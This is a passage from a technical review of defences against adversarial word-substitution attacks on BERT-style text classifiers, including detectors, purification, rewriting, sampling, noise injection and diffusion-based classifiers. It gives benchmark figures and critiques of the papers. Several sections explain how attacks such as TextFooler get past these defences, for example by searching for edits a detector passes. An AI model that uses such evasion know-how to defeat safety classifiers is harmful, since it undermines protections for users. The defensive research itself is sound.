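A2T needs a lot of compute here despite its faster attack, probably because it attacks the training set again before each epoch, while the methods that need less compute generate their texts once. For a model of BERT's size, even the higher multiples are manageable. Yang and colleagues report about two hours per epoch for ten-step PGD on IMDB with a single graphics card, or roughly 20 hours for ten epochs. They had not tried FAT on large language models because of the compute required.

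Adversarial training adds computation only during training. The trained classifier has the same architecture as before and classifies each text in a single run, whereas SAFER has to run the classifier many times per text to take its vote.

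## Experiments on detecting, cleaning or randomising inputs

Adversarial training needs access to the classifier's parameters. A developer who uses a classifier through another company's online service lacks that access, but can still control which texts to submit and how to combine the answers. Several defences need only this control. They filter out suspicious texts, rewrite texts, or classify many partial copies of each one. Related methods do need access to the model, because they change the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Most of these defences make each classification slower, and many also alter texts that nobody attacked.

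### Detecting attacked texts

Word attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, and a 2021 detector called FGWS looks for these replacements. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses each word's saliency, which measures how fast the score of the predicted label changes as the word's vector changes. Attacks concentrate on words with high saliency, so the pattern of saliency across a text can reveal an attack.

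TextShield first lets the classifier label the text. It then calculates every word's saliency with four different formulas, passes each set of values to a small recurrent network, and combines the four outputs into a verdict of "attacked" or "ordinary". An ordinary text keeps its first label. In a flagged text, a corrector treats word $i$ as suspect if its saliency $R_i$ satisfies

$$R_i > R_{\min} + \beta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}),$$

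where $\beta = 0.4$ worked best. If the saliencies in a review run from 0.1 to 0.9, the threshold is 0.42. The corrector would replace "wondrous", at 0.9, and "absorbing", at 0.5, with their most common synonyms, and the classifier would label the result.

The detector has to be trained on examples of attacks. Shen and colleagues gave it 2,000 successful adversarial texts per class and the same number of ordinary texts. In the main experiment they used four attacks and left the one being tested out of the training data. This is a fair precaution, but two of the four are a genetic attack and an improved version of it, so a detector tested on either one has still trained on a similar attack.

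| Dataset, with BERT | Clean accuracy, without → with TextShield | Accuracy on TextFooler's texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3% → 88.3% | 28.0% → 86.5% |
| AG News | 94.6% → 94.0% | 45.5% → 89.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% → 76.0% | 10.0% → 64.5% |

The attacked texts were apparently a fixed set of 1,000 per attack, made against the undefended classifier. That would explain why TextShield scored higher on the genetic attack's IMDB texts (90.5%) than on clean reviews. The right-hand column therefore measures resistance only to transferred examples. Results were weaker against BERT-ATTACK, at 63.0% on AG News, even though Shen and colleagues included that attack's texts in training for this test. The detector was also less effective against T3, which rewrites whole sentences, catching 76.8% of its AG News texts compared with 96.6% of TextFooler's.

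### False alarms on ordinary text

A detector does harm when it flags a text that nobody has edited. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, report how often this happens. They fine-tuned a second language model to tell attacked texts from ordinary ones, first on texts with arbitrary edits of the kind each attack makes, then on real adversarial examples. The table gives the detector's results for TextFooler.

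| Dataset | Attacked texts flagged | Ordinary texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 80.2% | 3.8% |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 90.6% | 18.9% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 83.6% | 2.6% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 87.6% | 11.0% |

At these rates, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 incoming texts are attacked, a detector with the SST-2 rates flags 91 of them and 1,871 of the 9,900 ordinary texts, so about 95% of its alarms are false. Even with the IMDB rates, three in four alarms are false. TextShield may have a similar problem. If its test sets held equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts, its published detection scores for word attacks imply that it flags roughly 3% to 11% of ordinary texts.

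The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to a flagged text. Blocking flagged texts would reject almost a fifth of the ordinary SST-2 sentences. Wang and colleagues instead make several altered versions of each flagged text, for instance by translating it into another language and back or by changing the tense of its verbs, and average the classifier's outputs. They also trained the classifier on such versions. As a result, a false alarm requires extra computation but rarely turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Clean accuracy did not fall on any of the four datasets, and on MR it rose from 86.4% to 87.0%.

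The detector offers less protection from an attacker who can check texts against it. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues made TextFooler search only for edits that the detector would pass. Its success rate against BERT on IMDB fell from 86.6% to 40.4%. Texts that pass go straight to the classifier, so such an attacker would leave accuracy at around 55%, compared with the 90.3% reported for the full defence. The comparison is approximate because the classifier in the full defence had extra training on altered texts.

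### Masking words and refilling them

Purification cleans every text without first trying to detect an attack. The idea comes from work on images, where a generative model removes an attack by adding random noise to a picture and then reconstructing it. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) adapts this to text. The method makes ten copies of each text, hides random words or inserts extra blanks, and uses BERT to fill the gaps. The classifier labels all ten copies, and the average of its probabilities determines the final label. This is meant to remove some of the attacker's words and make others ineffective by changing the words around them.

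The same process can also remove words from a review that nobody has attacked. For example, "The second half of the film is dull" is negative only because of its last word. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024), a later version of the method, masks 30% of the words, which means two in this review. The refills in the table are illustrative.

| Words masked | Text after refilling | Label |
|---|---|---|
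| "second", "film" | The first half of the show is dull | Negative |
| "of", "is" | The second half of the film is dull | Negative |
| "the", "dull" | The second half of this film is slow | Negative |
| "half", "dull" | The second part of the film is excellent | Positive |

In the last row, the remaining words don't show that the reviewer was bored, so the language model fills the gap with a word that is common in reviews. The process hides "dull" in a quarter of the copies. If the model replaces it with a positive word in half of those, a single copy has a 12.5% chance of getting the wrong label. With ten copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong or tied result is below 0.5%.

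Li and colleagues' own tests show the same effect. They ran versions of the defence on 100 IMDB reviews, so each percentage point is one review. They allowed TextFooler 12 candidate replacements per word.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 94% | 10% |
| One refilled copy | 87% | 20% |
| Ten refilled copies | 94% | 72% |
| Ten copies, classifier and refiller trained together | 95% | 76% |
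| Ten copies, joint training plus adversarial training | 93% | 86% |

Refilling each review only once made the classifier get seven more clean reviews wrong and gave little protection. Averaging over several refilled copies removed those extra errors and produced most of the robustness. Li and colleagues' examples also show that refilling alone is a poor way to clean text. TextFooler had changed "last forever" to "last endless" in one review, and several of the refilled copies still contained "endless". One copy also changed the reviewer's "powerboards" to "skateboards". The classifier was still 76% to 81% confident in the right label.

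Li and colleagues used the version in the last row of the table for their main experiments, so those results combine purification with the vector training described in the previous section. That weakens the claim that purification can be placed in front of any classifier, and they acknowledge that their system is not plug-and-play. The main results with BERT also depend heavily on how many replacements the attacker may try.

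| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler, 12 candidates per word | TextFooler, 50 candidates per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.1% → 93.0% | 20.4% → 81.5% | 2.8% → 51.0% |
| AG News | 92.0% → 90.6% | 32.8% → 61.5% | 19.4% → 34.9% |

The losses of 1.1 and 1.4 points support the complaint that purification damages ordinary text, but they are small. RoBERTa's reported loss on AG News is much larger, from 97.3% to 90.8%, but it is probably not real. The figures for undefended RoBERTa on AG News are identical to those for IMDB in all five columns, which suggests that somebody copied the row.

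MaskPure is designed to make the method fully separate from the classifier. Gietz and Kalita leave an existing BERT classifier unchanged and fine-tune only the model that fills the gaps, using ordinary texts from the same dataset. They reason that a model trained on news will fill the gaps with words that belong in news. They also suspect that training one model for both jobs, as Li and colleagues did, makes it worse at each. They tested the defence against TextFooler and the character attack DeepWordBug on AG News and IMDB, and report accuracy under attack up to 25% higher than earlier work on the hardest attacks. The method also supports certificates like RanMASK's.

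MaskPure can combine the classifier's predictions on its copies in several ways. Suppose the classifier gives the first of two classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16 on five copies. Averaging gives 0.726, while counting votes gives four out of five, or 0.8. Small changes to a word shift the average but usually not the vote count. An attacker who relies on scores therefore gets less information from votes about which edits are helping, which may explain part of the measured gain.

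*Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposes purifying text entirely by instructing a large language model to do it. A model that purifies text by rewriting it had appeared in 2023, although the paper presents masking as the only earlier method.

### Training a model to undo attacks

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) built ATINTER by training T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to reverse TextFooler's edits. They attacked the whole training set and saved every intermediate step, so a review with two replaced words gave two training inputs, one with the first replacement and one with both, each paired with the original text. They also added unattacked texts paired with themselves, to teach the model to leave such texts unchanged.

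This last step distinguishes ATINTER from random masking. Every text passes through the rewriter, which ideally leaves ordinary texts unchanged. The next table shows the effect on BERT. Gupta and colleagues report "adversarial accuracy", which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The right-hand column is that figure multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives the share of all texts classified correctly under attack.

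| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.4% → 22.1% |
| MR | 84.2% → 84.3% | 9.0% → 17.8% |
| MNLI | 83.5% → 83.0% | 0.9% → 13.4% |
| AG News | 94.9% → 94.7% | 17.3% → 69.1% |

Gupta and colleagues found that ATINTER lowered accuracy on clean SST-2 text by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for ADFAR, the best earlier defence in their comparison. On the validation set of 872 sentences they used, that meant four fewer correct answers with ATINTER and 22 fewer with ADFAR. ADFAR tries to detect attacks, then randomises the words of the texts it flags. Its developers had reported no loss of accuracy, but in this comparison it lost between 1.8 and 5.4 points across the four datasets.

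ATINTER has impressive clean accuracy but protects short texts poorly. On SST-2, the classifier still gets nearly four in five attacked sentences wrong. The protection also depends on the attacks used in training. With BERT on SST-2, BAE's success rate fell only from 66.1% to 65.8%, probably because BAE takes its replacements from a language model and TextFooler does not. Gupta and colleagues also trained a version without any attack, by randomly replacing 15% of the words in Wikipedia sentences and teaching T5 to restore them. This version reduced TextFooler's success rate only from 95.2% to 90.4%, while the version trained on TextFooler's output reduced it to 76.0%.

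The rewriter works better with new classifiers than with text on new subjects. Without retraining, the version trained on SST-2 cut TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa on the same dataset from 95.0% to 74.9%. On AG News, it left the success rate at 69.2%, while a rewriter trained on AG News reduced it to 27.0%. Larger rewriters also defended better. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, the success rate was 70.6% with the standard 220-million-parameter T5 and 54.1% with a three-billion-parameter T5, which is more than 25 times the size of the classifier it protects. Clean accuracy was almost the same with both.

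### Classifying samples of the text

Attackers usually change few words, so most of an attacked text is unchanged. Sample Shielding, the defence in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022), relies on this. It takes 30 or 100 random samples, each with about 30% of the text's words or sentences, classifies each sample and takes a majority vote. It does not fill in the missing words or retrain the classifier.

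In these experiments, the attacker works on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the finished text, on the assumption that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical queries. When the private copy had no sampling defence, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 91.3% to 1.0%. The website's classifier got 74.4% of the same texts right with word sampling and 78.1% with sentence sampling. Accuracy on clean texts was 86.8% with word sampling and 91.5% with sentence sampling. On AG News, whose texts often have only a sentence or two, sentence sampling restored accuracy to only 29.6%, compared with 75.5% for word sampling.

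When the attacker also has a copy of the shield, measured accuracy depends on whether the shield draws new random samples after the attack. On 100 IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, accuracy was 80% on the website, which draws again, and this makes the method appear even stronger. Accuracy was 18% on the attacker's own copy, with no second draw. Many of the attacker's apparent successes were therefore lucky draws, and any evaluation needs to account for this kind of randomness. Rusert and Srinivasan use the lower figures to compare their method with others. On IMDB, their 18% is well below the 45% reported for FreeLB++, while on AG News their 48% is close to its 52%.

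Sampling can fail badly on short texts, which Rusert and Srinivasan had not tested. If each sample keeps two of the eight words in "The second half of the film is dull", only a quarter of the samples contain "dull". Suppose the classifier labels those correctly but labels 70% of the others positive, because they contain nothing negative. The correct label then gets 25% + (75% × 30%) = 47.5% of the votes on average, and drawing more samples makes the wrong label more likely to win. Voting worked in the mask-and-refill example because most copies still contained the decisive word.

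In a retest by Gupta and colleagues, Sample Shielding cut BERT's clean accuracy from 94.9% to 90.8% on AG News, from 84.2% to 76.2% on MR and from 92.4% to 76.8% on SST-2. On MNLI, where each sample has to preserve the relationship between two sentences, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The defence also gave little protection on SST-2, where TextFooler still succeeded 93.4% of the time.

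### Changing the numbers inside the network

Deleting a word can remove all the evidence for a label, but a slight change to the network's internal numbers rarely does. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, use this in AdvFooler, which adds a little random noise to the input of every layer each time the model runs:

$$z_{l+1} = h_l(z_l + \epsilon_l), \qquad \epsilon_l \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I).$$

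Here $h_l$ is the calculation that layer $l$ performs, $z_l$ is its input, and $\nu$ sets the amount of noise. The developer needs only a small set of ordinary labelled texts, with no attack samples or retraining. They raise $\nu$ until clean accuracy on the labelled texts drops by an acceptable amount, which Hoang and colleagues set at about one point.

The noise disrupts the attack's ranking of words. In the TextFooler example from the first section, deleting "superb" left a probability of 0.70 and deleting "gripping" left 0.79. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to every returned probability, the attack puts these two words in the wrong order about 10% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 26%. Errors are more common when the attack compares synonyms, because their probabilities often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

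Hoang and colleagues compared AdvFooler with other defences for BERT on AG News.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Average queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 36.8% | 317 |
| SAFER | 94.4% | 46.7% | 333 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 49.9% | 357 |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 701 |
| RanMASK | 90.1% | 54.6% | 512 |

AdvFooler raises accuracy under attack by 13 points and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. FreeLB does just as well under attack and raises clean accuracy, but it requires training the classifier. AdvFooler does not correct the classifier's errors. Hoang and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noise is too weak to change most answers, and they note that adversarial examples for the original model then remain adversarial for the noisy one. An attacker with a noise-free copy of the model could use it to find such examples and then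 submit them. DiffuseDef, a later method, trains a diffusion model to remove noise from the internal representations.

PuRe makes a systematic change instead of a random one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, take the vectors that the last layer produces for a text's words, find the single direction that accounts for most of their size, and subtract it. If the rows of $X$ are the word vectors and $v_1$ is that direction, the step is

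$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\,v_1^{\top}.$$

For a text of two words with vectors $(2, 2)$ and $(4, -1)$, the main direction is horizontal. Removing it leaves $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -1)$. The hypothesis is that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so a representation without them should have fewer weak spots. But removing them discards a lot of information, in this example 80% of the vectors' squared length. Wang and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell sharply when they removed more than one direction.

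PuRe needs no attack samples, and its clean accuracy was comparable to that of the other methods on eight datasets. But the developer has to fine-tune the whole model with the subtraction in place, so PuRe could not protect a finished classifier behind an online service.

### Attack samples, altered texts and computing time

The methods differ in what they require, and differ even more in how much accuracy they lose. The table covers those with comparable figures for BERT. Changes in clean accuracy are in percentage points, and the range for Sample Shielding comes from Gupta and colleagues' retest.

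| Method | Needs attack samples | What it alters | Change in clean accuracy | Computation per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextShield | Yes | Flagged texts | −0.6 to −4.0 | 80–90 ms, against 20–30 ms for BERT alone |
| Wang and colleagues' detector | Yes | Flagged texts | 0.0 to +0.6 | A second model of BERT's size, plus several more runs for flagged texts |
| ATINTER | Yes | Any text the rewriter changes | +0.1 to −0.5 | 95 ms, against 22 ms for a retrained classifier |
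| Text Adversarial Purification | No | Every text | −1.1 to −1.4 | Ten refills and ten classifications |
| Sample Shielding | No | Every text | −4.1 to −42.1 | 30 to 100 classifications of shortened texts |
| AdvFooler | No | Every text's internal representation | −0.5 | Almost none |

Yuan and colleagues' criticism fits this group of defences better than it fits adversarial training. Both detectors and ATINTER need adversarial examples in advance, although a developer can produce them with a public attack. The methods that need none alter every text, and each of those in the table lost some clean accuracy. The loss varies widely, however. It is about a point for purification with ten copies and half a point for AdvFooler, and only Sample Shielding on short texts loses enough to make a classifier useless. For a busy service, running a model 20 or 100 times per text may be a bigger problem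 than losing one correct answer in a hundred.

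## Experiments on classifiers built from diffusion models

Every defence described so far keeps a conventional classifier and changes its training, its inputs or its internal numbers. Yuan and colleagues instead replaced the classifier with ROIC-DM, a diffusion model that starts from random numbers and turns them into a label by removing noise. They argue that this design makes the model robust without an added defence.

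### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Developers take a training example, usually an image, and add a little random noise in each of many steps until nothing recognisable is left. They train a network to predict the added noise, given the noisy example and the number of steps. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and have the network remove a little at a time.

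If $x_0$ is the original example, written as a list of numbers, its noisy version after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. ROIC-DM uses 1,000 steps, and its settings give these values:

| Step | Multiplier of the original | Standard deviation of the noise |
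|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

### How ROIC-DM classifies a text

ROIC-DM adds the noise to the label and leaves the text alone. AG News has four topics, so a label is a list of four numbers with a 1 for the right topic and 0 for the rest. The label for sports is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. In each training step, the program picks a text $x$ and a random step number $t$, adds the corresponding noise to the label to get $y_t$, and adjusts the network $f_\theta$ to lower the error in its prediction of that noise:

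$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\|\epsilon - f_\theta(x, y_t, t)\|^2\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the text reports a football match and the noise at step 250 is $(0.4, -0.8, 1.1, -0.3)$. The noisy label is then about $(0.28, 0.17, 0.76, -0.21)$, and its largest number is in the position for business. The network can still predict the noise, because the text shows that the original label was $(0, 1, 0, 0)$.

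BERT's encoder turns the text into a single vector, and a second vector represents the noisy label and the step number. The network multiplies the two vectors element by element, then passes the result through a few more layers to predict the noise.

A new text has no label to start from, so ROIC-DM begins with four random numbers and works backwards from step 1,000. At each step it uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean label:

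$$\hat{y}_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Bigl(y_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; f_\theta(x, y_t, t)\Bigr).$$

At each step, it moves the four numbers slightly towards this estimate and adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, the position of the largest number gives the answer. The text's vector stays the same throughout, so the encoder needs to run only once, and only the small layers are repeated over the 1,000 steps. Yuan and colleagues report no running times.

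ROIC-DM also has an "advisor", a conventional classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset. At every step, the model adds the advisor's class probabilities, for example $(0.01, 0.96, 0.02, 0.01)$, to the noisy label as an extra input. With a BERT advisor, ROIC-DM contains BERT twice, once as the encoder and once as the fine-tuned classifier.

### Whether noise on the label can protect against edits to the text

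Yuan and colleagues attribute the expected robustness to the size of the space the model has to learn. Training pairs each text with many noisy versions of its label, which produces a great variety of text-label pairs, but all of the added variety is in the labels. The network is not trained on reworded texts, as in A2T, or on shifted word vectors, as in PGD. If an attack replaces "superb" with "wondrous", the encoder produces a different vector, and all 1,000 steps use that vector.

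The mathematics of an ideal network makes the problem clearer. Suppose that, judging by the text's vector alone, label $k$ has probability $p_k$. The estimate of the clean label with the lowest expected squared error is then

$$\hat{y}_0[k] = \frac{p_k \exp\!\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_t[k]/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}{\sum_j p_j \exp\!\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_t[j]/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}.$$

At step 1,000, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is almost zero, so all the exponentials are close to 1 and the estimate is $(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4)$. A conventional classifier with the same encoder would output the same probabilities. The remaining steps pick one label at random with those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.7 for sports and 0.3 for business, a conventional classifier always outputs "sports", while an ideal ROIC-DM outputs "sports" in 70% of runs and "business" in 30%. The published formula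 for the reverse steps adds less noise than the standard one, so the real model's outputs may vary less. An attack that cuts the probability of sports from 0.7 to 0.2 harms both classifiers, because the diffusion steps add no evidence about the text.

A real network is not ideal, so training on noisy labels might happen to make its encoder less sensitive to synonyms. Experiments would have to show this, as the argument about text-label pairs gives no reason to expect it.

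### Clean accuracy

Yuan and colleagues compared ROIC-DM with BERT, three training methods and their own reimplementation of Text Adversarial Purification, the mask-and-refill defence. They used AG News, SST-2 (short film reviews) and MRPC, in which the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Clean accuracy | AG News | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.0% | 92.2% | 83.8% |
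| PGD | 94.8% | 93.2% | 84.3% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 92.2% | 83.8% |
| InfoBERT | 94.9% | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| Purification | 93.0% | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| ROIC-DM without an advisor | 91.8% | – | – |
| ROIC-DM with a BERT advisor | 95.1% | 94.1% | 90.8% |

The three training methods match or exceed undefended BERT's accuracy in all nine comparisons, and purification loses only 0.4 to 1.3 points. These results contradict the complaint that defence patches sacrifice too much accuracy. The diffusion architecture on its own loses 2.2 points on AG News, more than twice as much as purification does there.

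ROIC-DM's high clean accuracy therefore depends on the advisor. Yuan and colleagues tried three advisors on AG News, and ROIC-DM beat each one by a small margin. It scored 95.1% with BERT as advisor, against 94.0% for BERT alone. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it scored 93.8% against 93.4%, and with ALBERT, another BERT variant, 95.5% against 94.5%. Combining two classifiers often gives better results than either alone, whatever their design. Yuan and colleagues did not test BERT combined with a second conventional classifier, which would show whether diffusion contributes anything to these gains.

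ROIC-DM's 7.0-point gain over BERT on MRPC is much larger, but the paper's text doesn't mention it. The text gives ROIC-DM's largest lead over BERT as 2.9 points, which is actually its lead over InfoBERT on MRPC. Two of the baseline rows are also in doubt, because the table cites the TAVAT paper for PGD and a paper on flooding, the idea behind Flooding-X, for InfoBERT.

### Accuracy under attack

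The table gives accuracy under TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK on 500 texts from each dataset.

| Accuracy under attack | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-ATTACK | SST-2: TextFooler | SST-2: BERT-ATTACK | MRPC: TextFooler | MRPC: BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.5% | 14.6% | 13.9% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| PGD | 36.2% | 32.8% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| FreeLB | 34.8% | 12.7% | 19.4% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
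| InfoBERT | 30.4% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 16.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| Purification | 51.0% | 44.5% | 42.6% | 33.5% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ROIC-DM without an advisor | 60.3% | 46.4% | – | – | – | – |
| ROIC-DM with a BERT advisor | 78.7% | 49.0% | 55.4% | 46.4% | 53.3% | 38.3% |

ROIC-DM has the highest score in every column, and its leads are too large to be chance except under BERT-ATTACK on AG News. With 500 texts, sampling error is about four points in either direction, so its 4.5-point lead over purification there is weak evidence, and the 1.9-point lead without an advisor is no evidence. Yuan and colleagues describe the version without an advisor as much better than the best baseline under both attacks, but that is fair only for TextFooler, where it leads by 9.3 points.

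The comparison also leaves out FreeLB++, which did much better than plain FreeLB under TextFooler in the 2021 benchmark described earlier.

The effect of the advisor is hard to explain. Adding BERT's advice raises ROIC-DM's accuracy under TextFooler by 18.4 points, from 60.3% to 78.7%, even though TextFooler reduces BERT's own accuracy to 20.5% when attacking BERT alone. Perhaps an edit that fools one of the two networks often fails to fool the other. If so, the advisor should also help substantially against BERT-ATTACK, but it adds only 2.6 points there.

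TextFooler may also be a poor test of this model. Its search relies on a probability that falls gradually as the edits do more harm, but ROIC-DM is trained to produce an output close to one 1 and three 0s, however uncertain the class. Deleting an important word might therefore barely change the output, leaving the attacker nearly in the label-only setting, for which TextFooler was not designed. An advisor that made the final output more uniform would give the attacker even less information. Yuan and colleagues don't report which scores they passed to the attacks or how many queries the attacks made, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

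Random outputs can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. If a text had a 1% chance of a wrong answer on every run, an attacker who tried 300 edits would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer by luck. TextFooler failed on most AG News texts, so chance errors were probably rare on them. An attack adapted to ROIC-DM would average several runs before choosing each word, but neither attack in the study did so.

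### Errors in the paper, and the lack of a replication

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. An accuracy of 78.7% on 500 texts would mean 393.5 correct answers. Averaging several runs could produce that figure, but Yuan and colleagues mention only one sample and no repeated runs. On MRPC, PGD's accuracy under attack and attack success rate imply that it classified about 88% of the sample correctly before the TextFooler attack but only 65% before BERT-ATTACK. These two percentages should be the same, since both measure the model's accuracy without an attack.

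The paper's one worked example is labelled as AG News but is a film review. BERT-ATTACK changed its opening to read "the brutal is very smaller sad graphic than usual". Yuan and colleagues say the overall meaning is unchanged and count ROIC-DM's answer as a success. Few readers would recognise the original sentence, so the example is weak evidence that ROIC-DM resists edits that preserve meaning.

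ROIC-DM appeared as a preprint in January 2024. Yuan and colleagues promised to release the code after peer review, but their link leads only to GitHub's home page. There seems to be no peer-reviewed version, public code or independent replication. Without these, nobody can check which scores the model returned to the attacks or test it against stronger attacks.

### A diffusion layer inside an existing classifier

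To defend a BERT classifier, *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds a small diffusion layer between the encoder, which turns the words into vectors, and the final layer, which chooses a label. The diffusion layer adds noise to the vectors and removes it, so unlike ROIC-DM it acts on the numbers that an attack changes.

To train DiffuseDef, the developer first trains BERT with an existing method such as FreeLB++, then freezes it and trains only the diffusion layer, which learns to predict noise added to the vectors of ordinary texts. To classify a text, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of its vectors and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to each. It then runs five denoising steps on each copy and classifies the average. Five steps remove more noise than DiffuseDef added, so they may also remove part of the shift caused by an attack.

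In one example, an attack changed "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations", which changed the classifier's label from sports to world news. Li and colleagues translated the denoised vectors back into words with BERT's word predictor. After three denoising steps, "nations" had disappeared and the label was sports again. After five, the word was "united". Denoising also removed detail from the unattacked version, changing "embarrassing" to "a", but enough words about football remained for the classifier to label it correctly.

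The table shows the results for BERT, with 1,000 attacked texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary BERT | 94.4% | 10.2% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% |
| AG News | FreeLB++ with DiffuseDef | 94.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| IMDB | Ordinary BERT | 93.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
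| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 94.3% | 44.2% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ with DiffuseDef | 94.4% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| QNLI | Ordinary BERT | 90.8% | 21.5% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
| QNLI | FreeLB++ | 90.3% | 45.6% | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| QNLI | FreeLB++ with DiffuseDef | 90.3% | 66.7% | 65.3% | 64.4% |

Adding the diffusion layer to FreeLB++ changes clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Clean accuracy falls by 0.5 to 1.0 points when the starting model instead uses RSMI, a method that combines random smoothing with masking.

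These scores don't show whether DiffuseDef is more robust than ROIC-DM, because the two studies configured the attacks differently. Li and colleagues limited the share of words that an attack could change, and ordinary BERT did worse under TextFooler but better under BERT-ATTACK than it did in Yuan and colleagues' study. Even so, ROIC-DM shows no clear advantage over DiffuseDef, which adds to BERT rather than replacing it.

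Li and colleagues also removed one part of the defence at a time and attacked the rest on AG News.

| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| One copy instead of ten | 64.2% | 65.8% | 54.9% |
| No denoising | 57.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% |
| No adversarial training | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.5% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the diffusion layer gives about 80% accuracy under attack even when the rest of the model has had no adversarial training. The layer also needs no attacked texts or synonym set. On these figures, a defence patch can avoid both faults that Yuan and colleagues attribute to patches.

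But part of the gain probably comes from making the attacker's search harder. On AG News, TextFooler needed an average of 877 queries against DiffuseDef, compared with 426 against FreeLB++. Li and colleagues say that randomness in such defences makes the vulnerable words harder to find. Denoising also reduces the average distance between the internal vectors of attacked texts and those of the originals by only about 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66. That looks small beside a 30-point gain in accuracy, although a small movement can change the predicted label of a text near the boundary between two labels.

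Attacks that use the model's gradients depend less on its output scores and reduce accuracy more. Against T-PGD, which adapts the PGD search to produce text, DiffuseDef kept 59.4% accuracy on AG News and 50.3% on IMDB, while FreeLB++ alone kept 19.6% and 15.5%. Against SemAttack, another white-box method, DiffuseDef kept 68.1% on AG News but only 28.2% on IMDB, where FreeLB++ fell to 3.4%. The diffusion layer still helps, but accuracy is well below the 82% to 86% in the main results for these datasets.

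Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, discuss DiffuseDef and two mask-and-refill defences for text classifiers. They conclude that nobody has yet tested any of them with an adaptive attack that works backwards through the cleaning step, as researchers have done for images. ROIC-DM is not among the defences they discuss.

DiffuseDef is easier to examine than ROIC-DM because its code is public and ACL, a computational linguistics conference, accepted the paper. With the settings used for the main results, DiffuseDef needs 267 billion calculations to classify one text, compared with 46 billion for ordinary BERT and 459 billion for SAFER with ten copies.

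### Text classifiers that model the whole text

A conventional, or discriminative, classifier learns only the probability of a label given a text, $P(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns the probability of text and label together, $P(x, y)$, so it has to model how the words of a text fit together as well as which words separate the classes. It might therefore depend less on a few easily replaced words.

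Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on nine text datasets. Their diffusion classifier is much closer to the original idea of diffusion than ROIC-DM is. In training, it adds a short sentence stating the label to each text, replaces more and more of the words in both the text and the label with blanks, and learns to restore them. To classify a new text, it blanks only the label and fills it in.

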